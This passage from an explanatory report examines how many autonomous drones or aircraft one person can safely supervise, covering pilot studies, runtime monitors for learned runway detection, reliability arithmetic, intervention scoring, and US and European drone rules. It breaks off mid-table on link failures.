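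*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested larger fleets. Six professional drone pilots wore headsets showing a 3D model of a building site, where up to 15 simulated drones inspected the buildings. The researchers questioned the pilots during the flights to check what they knew about the drones and the mission. The pilots kept track of the situation with five to ten drones. With more, their workload rose and they switched to monitoring by exception, reacting to problems instead of anticipating them. This range is a rough guide because the study had only six participants and used an unusual display.

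#### Wing's delivery pilots

Oregon State University and the drone-delivery company Wing tested much higher numbers. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024), six working Wing pilots used the company's own software to supervise simulated deliveries around Dallas. The researchers excluded a seventh pilot because the simulator had the wrong settings. Each of the six completed a one-hour session with about 30 drones in the air, followed later the same day by one with an average of 76 and a maximum of 96.

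Each session included a nearby aircraft with people on board, then two at overlapping times, and finally bad weather. The researchers estimated workload on a scale from 0 to 100 using the pilots' heart rate, breathing, eyes, voice and forearm muscles. They also tracked where the pilots looked, asked them to rate their own workload, and tested their understanding of the situation.

Workload did not differ significantly between the smaller and larger fleets and generally stayed in the normal range of 20 to 59. The pilots' understanding of the situation was good to very good. These results also contradicted the researchers' computer model, which assumed that workload w grows with the logarithm of the number of drones n:

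w = a(1 + 0.5 ln n)

Here a is the workload from one drone. Increasing the number of drones from about 29 to 76 raises w by only 18%, but the model predicted average workloads of 78 and 92, both well into the overload range.

Six pilots are too few to support Adams and colleagues' claim that their results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones make pilots perform worse. The test found no significant difference but could have missed a real one, and all six pilots supervised the larger fleet after practising with the smaller one. Some pilots took a while to notice the weather change, and a few had still not paused operations minutes later, although the pilots knew roughly when the new weather report would arrive. The report appeared as plain text on a slide instead of in their usual weather tools, which may explain part of the delay.

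Even so, the study shows why a delivery pilot may be able to supervise far more aircraft than fan-out would suggest. Wing's drones respond to many unexpected events without help, so the pilot mainly watches the airspace and the weather. When the weather turns bad, she pauses operations for the whole system, which stops further drones from taking off. That takes the same effort with 30 drones as with 90, whereas the parcel supervisor has to find a new route for each aeroplane.

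### Ratios in commercial service

Delivery companies already fly several drones per person. Chancey and Politowicz give a ratio of one person to 24 drones for Zipline. The laboratory studies they list tested between two and eight aerial vehicles per person, except for one in which people supervised 12 missiles. They also quote another research team's answer, "it depends", to the question of how many vehicles a person can handle.

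Zipline's ratio shows that a company can run a service with 24 drones per operator, but not how close those operators come to their limit. Judging that would require knowing how often the drones needed help, how often two needed it at the same time, and how long each waited. NASA slides propose collecting neglect times and service times from the flights of Loon, a company that operated internet balloons. The slides also give an initial goal of one operator for four small delivery drones and a long-term goal of four operators for 400. Four people sharing 400 drones would handle simultaneous requests for help better than four people with 100 each, although one storm could still occupy all four.

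### From a measured ratio to an approved one

A company that wants permission to fly more aircraft per person could argue that the regulator should approve the proposed ratio because trained supervisors performed as well at that ratio as they did with fewer aircraft, in tests that used the real software and realistic problems. Adams and colleagues say one purpose of their research is to inform regulators.

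The argument for relying on measurements has some force, because the alternatives are worse. The fan-out formula gives a limit of 501 parcel aeroplanes per supervisor, and the workload model predicted overload for pilots who were coping well. Measurements also test the display, training and software together, as the supervisor will use them.

But a ratio measured on one task may not apply to another. Wing's pilots did not have to choose a new route for each drone or talk to air traffic control about it, and a fighter pilot who directs drones also has to fly his own aircraft. A new software version can also change the task if it requests help more often or in different situations. A company would therefore need to repeat at least part of the test after a major change.

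Tests also tend to spread problems out more evenly than real life does. The Wing study included two overlapping aircraft encounters, but the bad weather always came later, on its own. To test the parcel company's claim that one person can supervise ten aeroplanes, researchers would have to include a storm that affects all ten, and preferably an engine failure while the supervisor is rerouting them.

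The hardest objection to answer is that people in a simulator expect trouble. In a realistic hour with ten parcel aeroplanes, there is an 82% chance that nothing goes wrong. Researchers can't pay people to sit through hundreds of quiet hours, so they add problems. Each session had six ten-minute parts, and the Wing pilots faced a special event in three of them.

Records from real flights avoid this problem, but a company needs a lot of them. If supervisors respond in time to every problem during 3,000 flight hours, the company can be about 95% confident that late responses happen less than once per 1,000 hours. This assumes the hours are independent. If all 3,000 come from one calm summer, the company learns little about how supervisors respond during storms. It would learn more by recording every overlap and every long wait, since these are much more common than accidents.

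Regulators could approve different ratios for different conditions instead of a single number for all flights, whatever legal limits apply to the mission. By the parcel aeroplane's figures, one supervisor might handle ten aeroplanes in clear weather if colleagues watched the take-offs and landings. When thunderstorms are forecast, she should have no more than five, because she can reroute only five in half an hour.

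## What the limits of the AI system change

Thunderstorms add to the parcel supervisor's work because the aeroplane's software can't plan a route around them. Every automated aircraft has limits like this. Engineers know some of them before the first flight and discover others only when the software fails. A company can plan for a known limit by deciding in advance when a person must pay attention. Unknown limits are harder to plan for, because somebody or something has to watch for mistakes nobody has predicted.

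### The operating envelope

An aircraft's operating envelope is the set of conditions in which engineers have shown that its automation works. For the parcel aeroplane, it might include visibility of at least 5 km, a crosswind below 15 knots, and runway markings like those in the software's training pictures. EASA uses a related term, "operational design domain", for the conditions in which designers intend a machine-learning component to work. The two can differ, because designers may intend a system to land in light snow before anyone has shown that it can.

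If the crosswind at the destination rises to 20 knots, the parcel aeroplane should not land there. The supervisor can't land it by hand, so she has to choose another airport. She usually has plenty of time, because forecasts and airport weather reports show the wind rising long before the approach.

Engineers can't always define the envelope so precisely. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers often turn to machine learning because they can't write a complete specification of the task. They can set limits on speed, position and weather, but they can't list everything a camera might see. A low sun reflecting off a wet runway might confuse the parcel aeroplane even when visibility and wind are within limits.

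### Learned perception in unfamiliar conditions

Suppose the parcel aeroplane finds the runway with a camera and a neural network trained on thousands of pictures labelled with the runway's position. Such networks tend to be accurate on pictures like those in their training data and less accurate on others.

Pictures can become unfamiliar in two ways. In a "covariate shift", the scene contains the same things but looks different, for example because of fog, dusk or a dirty lens. In a "semantic shift", the scene contains something new, such as construction vehicles parked on the runway.

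The network still gives an answer in both cases. Neural networks are often too confident when they are wrong, so a high confidence score is weak evidence that the answer is right. For example, the supervisor might see a steady runway outline on her screen, drawn around a road beside the airport.

### How a system recognises unfamiliar conditions

Dario and colleagues sort the methods of catching such errors by what they check. The simplest method is a monitor that compares the flight with the written envelope. It can check the weather and the aeroplane's position and speed against set limits, or measure the picture's brightness and contrast. It misses any failure that happens within those limits.

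An "out-of-distribution" monitor checks whether a picture resembles the training data. One version uses a second network trained to compress and rebuild the training pictures. It rebuilds unfamiliar pictures badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy triggers a warning. Other versions use the features that the main network extracts to measure how far the picture is from its nearest neighbours in the training data.

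But the network can locate the runway correctly in unfamiliar conditions and misplace it in familiar ones. Suppose the parcel fleet makes 1,000 approaches, 50 of them in unfamiliar conditions, and the network misplaces the runway on 10 of those 50 and on 5 of the other 950. A monitor that recognised unfamiliar conditions perfectly would warn 50 times, but 40 of the warnings would be unnecessary, and it would miss 5 of the 15 errors.

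Other monitors are therefore designed to predict whether this particular network is about to make an error, which Dario and colleagues call "out-of-model-scope" monitoring. Some compare the network's outputs over time. If the estimated runway jumps sideways, changes size abruptly or disappears from one image to the next, the network is probably wrong.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking the network's internal features instead. Researchers first identify the features that the network relies on when it estimates the runway's position correctly. During a landing, the monitor checks whether those features are present and discards the estimate if they are not. This could catch cases where the picture looks normal but the network gives a confident answer for the wrong reasons. The method works only if the researchers have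 identified the right features, which is hard to prove.

### How early a warning comes

A warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of research on robots, defines lead time as the interval between an alarm and a specified failure event, and notes that the figure is meaningless unless both the alarm and the event are identified. For a landing, lead time could be measured to the moment when the network first misplaces the runway, or to the last moment when a go-around would still work. A supervisor needs the second measure because it shows how much time is left to act.

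| Problem on the parcel flight | When a warning could come | Who or what could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast fog at the destination | Hours before landing | The supervisor, by choosing another airport |
| Fog that thickens unexpectedly on final approach | Seconds before the last safe go-around | An automatic go-around, or a supervisor who is already watching |
| A familiar-looking picture that the network misreads | Possibly never | A supervisor or computer with an independent source of position |

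On final approach, the parcel supervisor has 3 seconds to notice a problem. A monitor that checks one picture per second and waits for five doubtful pictures in a row, to avoid false alarms, would warn her too late. If it warned after one doubtful picture, she would have time, but she would also get more false alarms and trust the monitor less.

In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), from Stanford University and the US Air Force, designed an alert for test pilots and tried to control how often it comes too late. Test pilots fly demanding manoeuvres in aircraft whose behaviour engineers don't yet fully understand. In the team's simulation, the pilot pushes the rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second. The manoeuvre counts as unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, half the acceleration due to gravity.

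The researchers simulated many slightly different aircraft until they had 50 unsafe runs. Their monitor uses the last three readings, taken 0.05 seconds apart, to predict the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead. It then gives the predicted state a lower score if that state is closer to the unsafe runs than to the safe ones.

To choose the alert threshold, the researchers rank the scores of the 50 unsafe runs from lowest to highest. The score of a new unsafe run is equally likely to fall into any of the 51 places before, between or after them. If the monitor alerts at any score up to the 46th, it misses a new unsafe run only when that run's score falls into one of the last five places, a chance of 5 in 51, or about 10%. This is an example of conformal prediction. They trained the monitor on ten different sets of runs and tested it on 500 more, and the share of late or missing alerts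 stayed below their chosen limit.

The guarantee applies only if the real aircraft behaves like one of the simulated ones. Guaranteeing a lower miss rate also requires more examples of unsafe runs. With 50 unsafe runs, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1 in 51. To guarantee 1 in 20,000, the researchers would need 19,999 unsafe runs, which is feasible in a simulator but not in the air.

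Feldman and colleagues intend the quarter-second warning to give the pilot time to abort the manoeuvre. That seems optimistic, since the FAA's autopilot guidance allows a pilot at least one second just to recognise a failure. An automatic recovery system could respond to a warning that short. To warn a person in time, the monitor would have to predict several seconds ahead, which would make its predictions less accurate.

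### How reliable the software and the person must be

Some problems will get past every monitor, and others will reach a supervisor who can't fix them in time. Whether this is acceptable depends on how often it happens:

rate of problems needing a person × chance that the person fails ≤ accepted rate of serious outcomes

Suppose the parcel company accepts at most one serious outcome per million flight hours. If its supervisors fail to correct one problem in 100, the company can accept software that needs correction at most once every 10,000 flight hours. The table gives the same calculation for supervisors with other failure rates.

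| Chance that the person fails | Shortest acceptable average time between problems |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 flight hours |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 flight hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 flight hours |
| 1 in 20,000 | 50 flight hours |

The parcel aeroplane has a problem once every 50 flight hours, so to meet the accepted rate its supervisor would have to fail on fewer than one in 20,000 problems. No study of people watching for rare events suggests anyone can do this. The people in Mackworth's study missed about one signal in six in their first half hour. Even with a very good alert and a check every five minutes, the parcel supervisor missed one problem every 6,800 flight hours, about 150 times the accepted rate.

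The condition assumes that every problem the supervisor fails to correct ends badly. In practice the aeroplane may recover on its own by holding, climbing or turning back. If this contingency behaviour works in 19 of every 20 such cases, the supervisor can fail once in 1,000 problems, instead of once in 20,000, and still meet the condition. That is still demanding, but the contingency behaviour relaxes the requirement as much as making the software 20 times more reliable would.

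The two numbers on the left of the condition also affect each other. Suppose the company improves its software until it needs help only once in 10,000 hours, which looks acceptable with a supervisor who fails once in 100 problems. If she then gets as little practice as Ben and, like him, fails half the time, the company has one serious outcome every 20,000 hours. The old software with the well-practised supervisor had one every 5,000 hours, so making the software 200 times more reliable has made the flights only four times safer.

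The same event can also both cause a problem and keep the supervisor from noticing it. Fog that makes the camera misplace the runway also hides the runway from a supervisor who watches through that camera. In fog, she might miss nearly all such errors, however many she catches in clear weather. The company should therefore check the condition separately for situations where the software is most likely to fail.

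### What a clean record proves

A company can't choose the rate of problems. It has to measure it, and a good system produces few problems to count. If problems occur at a constant rate r per hour, the chance of seeing none in N hours is

e^(−rN)

If problems occur at an average rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in N hours falls to 5% when rN is about 3. A test with no problems in N hours therefore shows, at 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 3/N. To show that the software needs a person to intervene less than once in 10,000 hours, the parcel company needs 30,000 hours without a problem. If each aeroplane flies 880 hours a year, that takes one aeroplane 34 years or a fleet of 20 about 20 months. One problem during the test raises the requirement to about 47,000 hours.

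The company also has to show that its supervisors fail less than once in 100 problems. By the same rule, they would need to handle about 300 problems in a row without a failure. If real problems occur once in 10,000 hours, encountering that many would take 3 million flight hours, the same number needed to prove the final limit of one per million directly. So the company has to create most of the problems in a simulator, where people expect trouble.

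The true failure rate may be lower than the upper limit. A system that has flown 100 hours without a problem may be excellent, and engineers may have good reasons to think so from simulation, design reviews and tests of separate parts, but the flights alone can't establish it. The flights are also evidence only for the conditions they covered.

#### Joby's flight across the United States

In September 2026, a converted Cessna Caravan flew itself across the United States in stages. Joby Aviation's *Joby Completes First-Ever Fully Autonomous Flight Across the United States* (2026) states that it flew 3,199 miles "with zero control inputs from its onboard safety pilot". The aircraft taxied, took off, navigated and landed by itself while people in California and South Carolina supervised it from up to 2,323 miles away. The route included a busy airport in Phoenix, and the aircraft rerouted around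 thunderstorms.

At about 190 miles per hour, a typical cruising speed for a Caravan, 3,199 miles takes roughly 17 hours. Even if nobody had needed to correct anything, that much flying would support only the claim that problems occur less often than about once every six hours. The parcel aeroplane, with its unacceptable rate of one problem every 50 hours, would fly 17 hours without a problem about 71% of the time.

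A flight with "zero control inputs" from the person on board may still have involved intervention from the ground. According to Joby Aviation's *Joby Autonomous Aircraft Begins Cross-Country Tour* (2026), the pilot in command is a remote pilot on the ground, who supervises the flight, updates the flight plan and talks to air traffic control. A new route around a thunderstorm is an intervention if the remote pilot sends it. Judging how much supervision the aircraft needed would require knowing how many instructions the remote pilot sent and what would have happened without each of them.

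Joby also reports more than 400 flights and 800 automated hours in total, but doesn't claim that they were all free of interventions. If they had been, they would support a rate below about one intervention in 267 hours, much stronger than the result from the crossing but still far from one in 10,000. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Autonomous aircraft capabilities showcased by AFWERX, Joby at Department-Level Exercise* adds that the aircraft's flights around Hawaii, controlled from Guam, all had a safety pilot on board and required no manual inputs.

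The flights show that the automation can handle ordinary trips between real airports, which engineers could not have learned from a simulator alone. The flights also tested long-distance supervision over a data link. The safety pilot was still a sensible precaution. Szondy's *Historic first US coast-to-coast autonomous flight completed* (2026) notes that the aircraft has an experimental certificate, which is for development rather than routine commercial service.

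Merlin, another US company, has also tested its automation in a Caravan with safety pilots on board, including in Alaska for the FAA in 2023. It plans to use its system alongside human crews first and reduce the crew later. This would let Merlin collect many flight hours while pilots can still correct the software. To learn from those flights how much supervision the system needs, Merlin would have to record every correction, including small ones.

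### Rating the interventions

Counting interventions gives a slightly late turn the same weight as a near-crash. In Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025), Joslin, a former FAA test pilot who teaches at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, proposed scoring them by seriousness. His Pilot Intervention Rating Scale has three levels, based on whether the pilot intervened, whether the flight could continue using normal procedures, and whether the aircraft or any people were in danger. Within each level, the score depends on whether the pilot used an existing procedure or had to improvise.

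| Condition | What the intervention avoided | Score with an existing procedure | Score with an improvised procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Inconvenience, with no safety consequences | 1 | 2 |
| Abnormal | Minor damage or minor injury | 3 | 4 |
| Emergency | Major damage, serious injury or death | 5 | 6 |

The improvised cases are especially useful to designers because they show where the pilot handled something no procedure covered. Joslin also wants evaluators to check whether each intervention was right. A nervous safety pilot may take over from software that was doing well, and could even make the flight less safe.

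The scale has had only a limited trial. In a conference talk, *Pilot Intervention Rating Scale*, Joslin explains that he had no access to companies' flight-test records, so he used safety reports that pilots had voluntarily sent to a NASA-run system. He searched for "automation", "intervention" and related words, found 139 reports, and narrowed these down by reading them, excluding cases in which pilots corrected their own mistakes or each other's. The reports he kept scored from 1 to 5, with a fairly even split between normal and emergency interventions.

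In one report, the cockpit guidance showed the aircraft exactly on course, but the pilot had to intervene to avoid missing the runway. Joslin scored this intervention as a 5, the top level, as he does any intervention during take-off, departure, approach or landing. He scored an intervention as a 1 when a pilot slowed an aircraft flying at 270 knots at 7,000 feet, where the US limit is 250 knots.

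Joslin scored the reports himself. Nobody had verified them, and none described its automation as AI, so the trial shows that one person can apply the scale, but not that the scale measures an AI system's reliability. It would be useful to know whether two evaluators who saw the same flight would give the same score.

Evaluators might rate the same intervention differently. Suppose the supervisor of a parcel aeroplane sends it a new heading half an hour before it would reach a storm. The aeroplane is in no danger and she uses a normal procedure, which suggests a rating of 1. But the storm might have destroyed the aeroplane if she had not acted, which suggests a 5. If evaluators choose the 1, a supervisor who always acts early will make the software look less dependent on her than it is. Evaluators should therefore also record what the aeroplane would probably have done without her, perhaps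 by replaying the flight in a simulator.

A log of interventions also leaves out problems that the supervisor missed. The company can find some of these, such as a slow navigation drift, by comparing each flight with its plan afterwards.

### After a software update

Engineers use the interventions they record to improve the software, but the old version's record does not apply to the improved version. For example, in December 2022 the US Air Force and DARPA, the US defence research agency, began testing controllers that had learned to fly through machine learning. They used the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force has modified for experiments. In September 2023, one of the controllers flew a mock dogfight against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots in the X-62A could switch the controller off, but DARPA reported in 2024 that they did not have to do so during the dogfights.

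DARPA also reported that the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. This was a fast way to develop a learned controller, and the safety pilots made it acceptable to fly new versions so soon. But because the software kept changing, the flights can't be counted together as a takeover-free record for one system. Even if the software had stayed the same, 21 flights without a takeover would show only that the chance of needing a takeover was below about 13% per flight.

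Strictly, an update should return the count of hours to zero, because retraining a neural network can change its response to any picture, including those it used to handle well. If the parcel company updates its 20 aeroplanes every three months, each version collects only about 4,400 hours. A clean record of that length supports a rate below one in about 1,470 hours, so the company would never demonstrate a rate of one in 10,000 from flight hours alone.

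The objection to this strict rule is that it discourages companies from fixing known faults. If each update meant months of closer supervision, the parcel company might keep using a version that it knows misreads wet runways. Most updates also leave much of the system unchanged. A new airport map shouldn't affect how the aeroplane handles an engine failure, provided the engineers can show that the two parts are separate.

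Companies can learn a good deal about an update before it takes control of an aircraft. Engineers can replay pictures from earlier flights through the new network and look for answers that have become worse. They can also run the new version on board while the old one flies, and compare their commands. Neither test is complete, because neither shows what would have happened if the aircraft had followed the new version's commands where the two differed, such as turning left instead of right.

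A period of closer supervision after an update covers part of this gap, but it can't replace the old version's record. If the new version has introduced a problem that occurs once in 100 hours, 300 hours of flying have a 95% chance of revealing it. For a problem that occurs once in 10,000 hours, the chance is only 3%.

Closer supervision after an update also helps the supervisor, because she is used to the old version and may confuse the new version's normal behaviour with faults. If the parcel company retrains the runway camera's network, it could give her one aeroplane instead of ten during landings until the fleet has made 300 landings without a problem. That would be evidence that the failure rate is below about one in 100 landings. Her work in cruise need not change, because the aeroplane doesn't use that network there.

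## How the requirement changes across civil missions

The parcel supervisor watches every landing closely and has time to spare in cruise. In another civil job, she might still take 12 seconds to respond, but she would be needed at different moments. A delivery drone hovers over a customer's garden every few minutes, a survey drone stays near the ground for its whole flight, and an air taxi carries passengers.

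### Take-off, cruise and approach

The time available varies greatly even within one flight. Suppose the parcel aeroplane's engine fails just after lift-off, leaving 5 seconds to lower the nose before the aeroplane loses too much speed.

| Phase | Time available | Time left to notice the problem | How the supervisor helps most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after lift-off | 5 seconds | None | By checking the runway, wind and route before the start |
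| Cruise | 90 seconds | 78 seconds | By dealing with weather, traffic and slow drifts |
| Final approach | 15 seconds | 3 seconds | By watching continuously, ready to command a go-around |

The supervisor can't correct an engine failure just after lift-off, so the software has to. She can stop a take-off while the aeroplane is still on the runway, but if the take-off roll lasts 20 seconds, she has to notice the problem in the first 8 for her command to take effect before lift-off. Her best opportunity to intervene is before the roll, when she can keep the aeroplane on the ground. She can't do that on approach, because the aeroplane has to land somewhere before its fuel runs out.

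Watching every take-off and landing is practical only if they make up a small part of the flight, as they do for the parcel aeroplane, where they take ten minutes out of two hours. A delivery drone might fly for only ten minutes, spending one minute taking off and another hovering over the customer's garden. With 30 drones in the air, about six are taking off or delivering at any moment, and nobody can watch six closely. The company therefore has to make both phases safe without a person watching, and use its supervisors for problems that develop slowly or affect many drones at once.

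### US rules for small drones

Part 107, the main US rule for drones under 55 pounds (25 kg), requires a separate pilot for each drone in flight, whether the drone follows a stored route or someone steers it by hand. A person may not fly, act as remote pilot in command of, or serve as visual observer for more than one drone at a time, according to CustomsMobile's *Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft*. A company that wants one pilot to handle several at once needs a waiver or has to operate under other rules.

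In August 2025, the FAA (2025) proposed Part 108, which would replace many of these waivers and cover routine flights beyond the pilot's sight, generally below 400 feet (about 120 metres). The proposal attracted more than a million comments, and the final text went to the White House for review on 10 July 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that it was still there on 3 December, four days before the deadline Congress had set. Because the final text has not been published, it is impossible to tell what the FAA has changed. The right-of-way rules may be different, because the agency asked for further comments on them when it reopened the consultation in January 2026 with the notice *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*.

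#### The flight coordinator

Under the proposal, an operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety of the whole operation. A flight coordinator would oversee the aircraft in the air and intervene if necessary, which is the same job as the parcel supervisor's. Neither would need a pilot certificate, according to an FAA fact sheet.

The flight coordinator would also have simplified controls, sending high-level commands while software keeps the drone stable in normal and abnormal conditions. Industry groups complained that this effectively rules out flying by hand, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). An article in DroneXL (2025) proposes a separate category for low-risk flights, in which a certificated pilot either steers the drone or uses a simple stored route.

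Manual control is more practical for some missions than for others. A person inspecting a bridge with a drone at walking pace may steer better than software that has never encountered a similar bridge. But a coordinator supervising 30 delivery drones can't fly one manually without neglecting the other 29.

Transport unions want flight coordinators to be better qualified. Coordinators would need five hours of supervised experience on the particular make and model, and five hours every 12 months to stay current, according to the training school Pilot Institute. TTD, a federation of US transport unions, calls five hours too low in *FAA Must Prioritize Safety When Allowing “Beyond Visual Line of Sight”* (2025), and points out that airline and charter pilots need at least 25 with a check pilot. It also objects to counting hours flown in training.

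With more hours, coordinators would learn the routine, but they would rarely face an emergency. If a drone needed help as rarely as the parcel aeroplane, a trainee supervising one drone would have about a 10% chance of facing a real problem in five hours, and a 39% chance in 25 hours. Either way, she would have to learn most emergency responses in a simulator.

The unions also want remote pilots to hold certificates equivalent to those of commercial pilots. The FAA argues that pilot certification does not suit aircraft this automated. A coordinator who can't move the controls would have no use for much of a pilot's handling skill, but still needs to understand weather, airspace and emergency decisions, which pilots also learn about. A certificate designed for remote supervision might meet the unions' concern without requiring skills that the job doesn't use.

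#### How many aircraft each coordinator may have

Part 108 would allow the number of aircraft per coordinator to vary. According to Pilot Institute, the manufacturer's manual would have to state how many aircraft one coordinator can handle. Nilsson (2025) explains in *The BVLOS Rulemaking* that the operator would also have to keep each coordinator's load within what she can safely manage in both normal and emergency conditions. FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* reports that the FAA would judge proposals to fly several drones case by case.

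Having both limits makes sense because the manufacturer knows how often its drone signals for help, while the operator knows the local weather and how experienced the coordinators are. The manufacturer also has a commercial reason to state a high limit, since a higher limit lets customers spend less on staff.

The limit on how many aircraft one person may supervise could depend heavily on what counts as "emergency conditions", which the FAA will have to decide. Part 108 would not cover aircraft as large as the parcel aeroplane, but under the same test its supervisor could oversee at most five aeroplanes if a storm across all their routes counts as an emergency she has to manage alone, and perhaps ten if it doesn't.

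The proposal also limits how many aircraft a company can have active at once. A delivery company with an operating permit, the simpler kind of approval, could have up to 100, but this does not entitle one coordinator to supervise them all. Companies that want larger fleets, or want to fly over denser areas, would need an operating certificate, which involves a formal safety management system and closer FAA oversight.

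#### Duty and rest

Operations staff could work up to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week, according to Pilot Institute. They would need 10 continuous hours of rest in every 24 and at least one day off a week. A coordinator could therefore work three 14-hour days and an 8-hour day in one week.

These limits address tiredness, but they don't limit how long someone can watch without a break, and Mackworth's watchers were missing more signals within an hour. The ten hours of rest also have to include meals and the commute both ways. A company whose coordinators mostly watch quiet screens would need to schedule breaks within the shift, even if the final rule leaves the daily limit at 14 hours.

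### Four kinds of mission

In package delivery, how people supervise drones depends on how many are flying. A drone that loses all lift at 60 metres hits the ground in about 3.5 seconds, too soon for a supervisor to save it, so designers have to rely on spare motors, a parachute or a route that avoids people. A supervisor can help with bad weather or closed airspace by pausing the whole fleet with one command, as Wing's pilots could.

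The proposed delivery permit therefore limits what a falling drone could hit and how hard. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025) lists a maximum weight of 55 pounds and a maximum population density of Category 3. The categories range from 1 (more than a mile from any group of ten people) to 5 (within half a mile of a group of at least 2,500).

On a pipeline survey, there are usually few people below, and the main danger is to other aircraft. If a drone at the proposed speed limit of 87 knots meets a helicopter flying towards it at 100 knots, they close a gap of 2 km in 21 seconds. The supervisor needs 12 of those seconds to respond, which leaves her 9 seconds to notice the helicopter, and she can do so only if her screen shows it. A system that detects traffic and turns the drone away automatically would be more useful than closer watching.

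The proposal would let drones fly within 50 feet (15 metres) of pipelines, power lines and similar structures without further FAA approval, if the owner agrees. The rationale is that other aircraft rarely fly so close. Helicopter operators dispute this. VAI's *Part 108*, from their trade association, reports that a small sample of members flew more than 25,000 hours a year within 50 feet of structures. It also notes that drones there would have right of way and could follow looser rules on detecting other aircraft. The association has an interest in keeping that airspace, and the figure doesn't show how often drones and helicopters would meet, but it does cast doubt on the assumption that few aircraft fly there.

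On survey flights, supervisors have to check the quality of the pictures as well as the safety of the flight. A drone can fly perfectly and still bring back useless pictures if its camera goes out of focus. Its supervisor might need to check the pictures every two minutes but the flight only every ten.

Crop spraying uses heavier aircraft close to the ground. The proposed weight limit for farm drones is 1,320 pounds (600 kg), and a drone that loses lift at 3 metres hits the ground in less than a second, so the supervisor's most important task is to make sure nobody is in the field before the flight starts. The proposal would also keep people away from the aircraft, because permits would confine these flights to Category 1 areas and forbid spraying over people. It would limit each operator to ten active aircraft. NAAA, the trade association for agricultural aviation, describes the flight coordinator's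 duty as tactical oversight of individual aircraft, which is easier for a farm operator with ten aircraft than for a delivery company with 100.

The parcel aeroplane is too heavy and flies too high for Part 108, under which private data services would check planned drone routes for conflicts and monitor whether drones keep to them. It shares airports with aircraft carrying passengers, so its supervisor has to talk to air traffic controllers. Those conversations, and the short time available on approach, keep the number of aircraft she can supervise at once low. Her company would also need exemptions from rules that assume a pilot on board. Joby's remotely supervised Caravan still carried a safety pilot.

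Some flights combine these missions. In November 2026 the FAA granted a waiver for a Skyways drone to fly from Louisiana to an offshore platform. RTTNews' *FAA Authorizes Long-Range Drone Operations Over Gulf Of America* (2026) reports that the flight will inspect a pipeline route and then simulate a delivery. Flying over open water puts few people at risk but leaves the drone with little choice of where to land.

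An air taxi differs from the others because a failure can kill its passengers. Suppose it has problems as often as the parcel aeroplane and its contingency behaviour is equally reliable, but its operator accepts only one serious outcome per 100 million flight hours, a hundredth of the parcel company's rate. Its supervisor may then fail on no more than one problem in 100,000, compared with one in 1,000 for the parcel supervisor. Giving each air taxi its own supervisor won't achieve that failure rate, so the aircraft itself has to be much more reliable.

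A passenger may also faint or panic while the aircraft is flying perfectly, and the supervisor may have to talk to them for several minutes. If she is supervising three air taxis, as in the Wisk and NASA simulation, the other two need either another supervisor or enough automation to fly without her attention during that time.

In the table below, the drone and air taxi times are estimates, and the cargo times are the parcel aeroplane's assumed values.

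| Mission | Time available | Who is mainly at risk | Fallback | US supervision required or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package delivery by small drone | Seconds after a mechanical failure, minutes before bad weather | People below | Return, land at a chosen spot or open a parachute | One person per drone under Part 107 without a waiver. Proposed: a coordinator may have several, with 100 active per permit |
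| Pipeline survey | About 20 seconds when meeting a helicopter | Crews of low-flying aircraft | Move away from traffic, then return or land | Same, with 25 active per permit |
| Crop spraying | Less than a second after losing lift | People in the field | Stop spraying and land in the field | Proposed: coordinator oversees individual aircraft, with 10 active per permit |
| Remotely supervised cargo | 90 seconds in cruise, 15 on approach | People below and in other aircraft | Hold, divert or land automatically | Outside Parts 107 and 108. Needs individual approval |
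| Passenger air taxi | Seconds when hovering, minutes in cruise | Passengers and people below | Land at the nearest suitable site | Part 108 would not allow passengers |

The FAA may eventually reduce the need for individual approvals. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) includes a plan to allow more complex drone flights by using the agency's framework for aircraft automation, which assigns categories task by task.

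### The European method

European regulators consider the risk of the particular flight more than the type of mission. For many flights beyond the pilot's sight, operators use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which an international group of aviation authorities developed and EASA adopted. The operator first determines a ground risk class, which rises with the drone's size and speed and the number of people below, and then an air risk class, from a to d, based on the chance of meeting other aircraft. The two classes together determine which of six assurance levels applies. At higher levels, the operator must provide stronger evidence that the operation is safe.

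For example, a drone less than a metre across has a ground risk class of 3 over thinly populated farmland and 5 over a typical town, before the operator takes steps to reduce the risk. With an air risk class of b, the farmland flight is at level II and the town flight at level IV.

The level affects the supervisor's working conditions as well as the drone. At level II, the operator needs a policy under which remote crew declare themselves fit to fly. At level IV, the operator also has to set suitable duty and rest times for the operation. An operator could therefore have to justify a 14-hour shift rather than rely on a general limit.

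SORA also limits delays where a drone has to avoid other aircraft. The drone must carry out the pilot's command within 5 seconds in class b and within 3 seconds in class c. The parcel aeroplane's radio link takes 1 second and its first movement another 3, so a drone with the same delays would take 4 seconds, which meets the limit for class b but not for class c.

SORA sets no standard number of drones per pilot, so each operator must show that its own ratio is safe. This is more flexible than the proposed US fleet limits, but harder for a regulator to check. SORA also excludes flights that carry people, which fall into a stricter European category that requires certified aircraft and licensed remote pilots.

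### When the link fails

All of these arrangements assume that the supervisor can communicate with the aircraft. When the radio link fails, the aircraft has to switch to its contingency behaviour. The following example shows how this might work for the parcel aeroplane in cruise.

| Time since the last message | What the aeroplane does | What the supervisor does |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 seconds | Follows its last instruction and tries a backup link | Checks whether the fault is in her own equipment |
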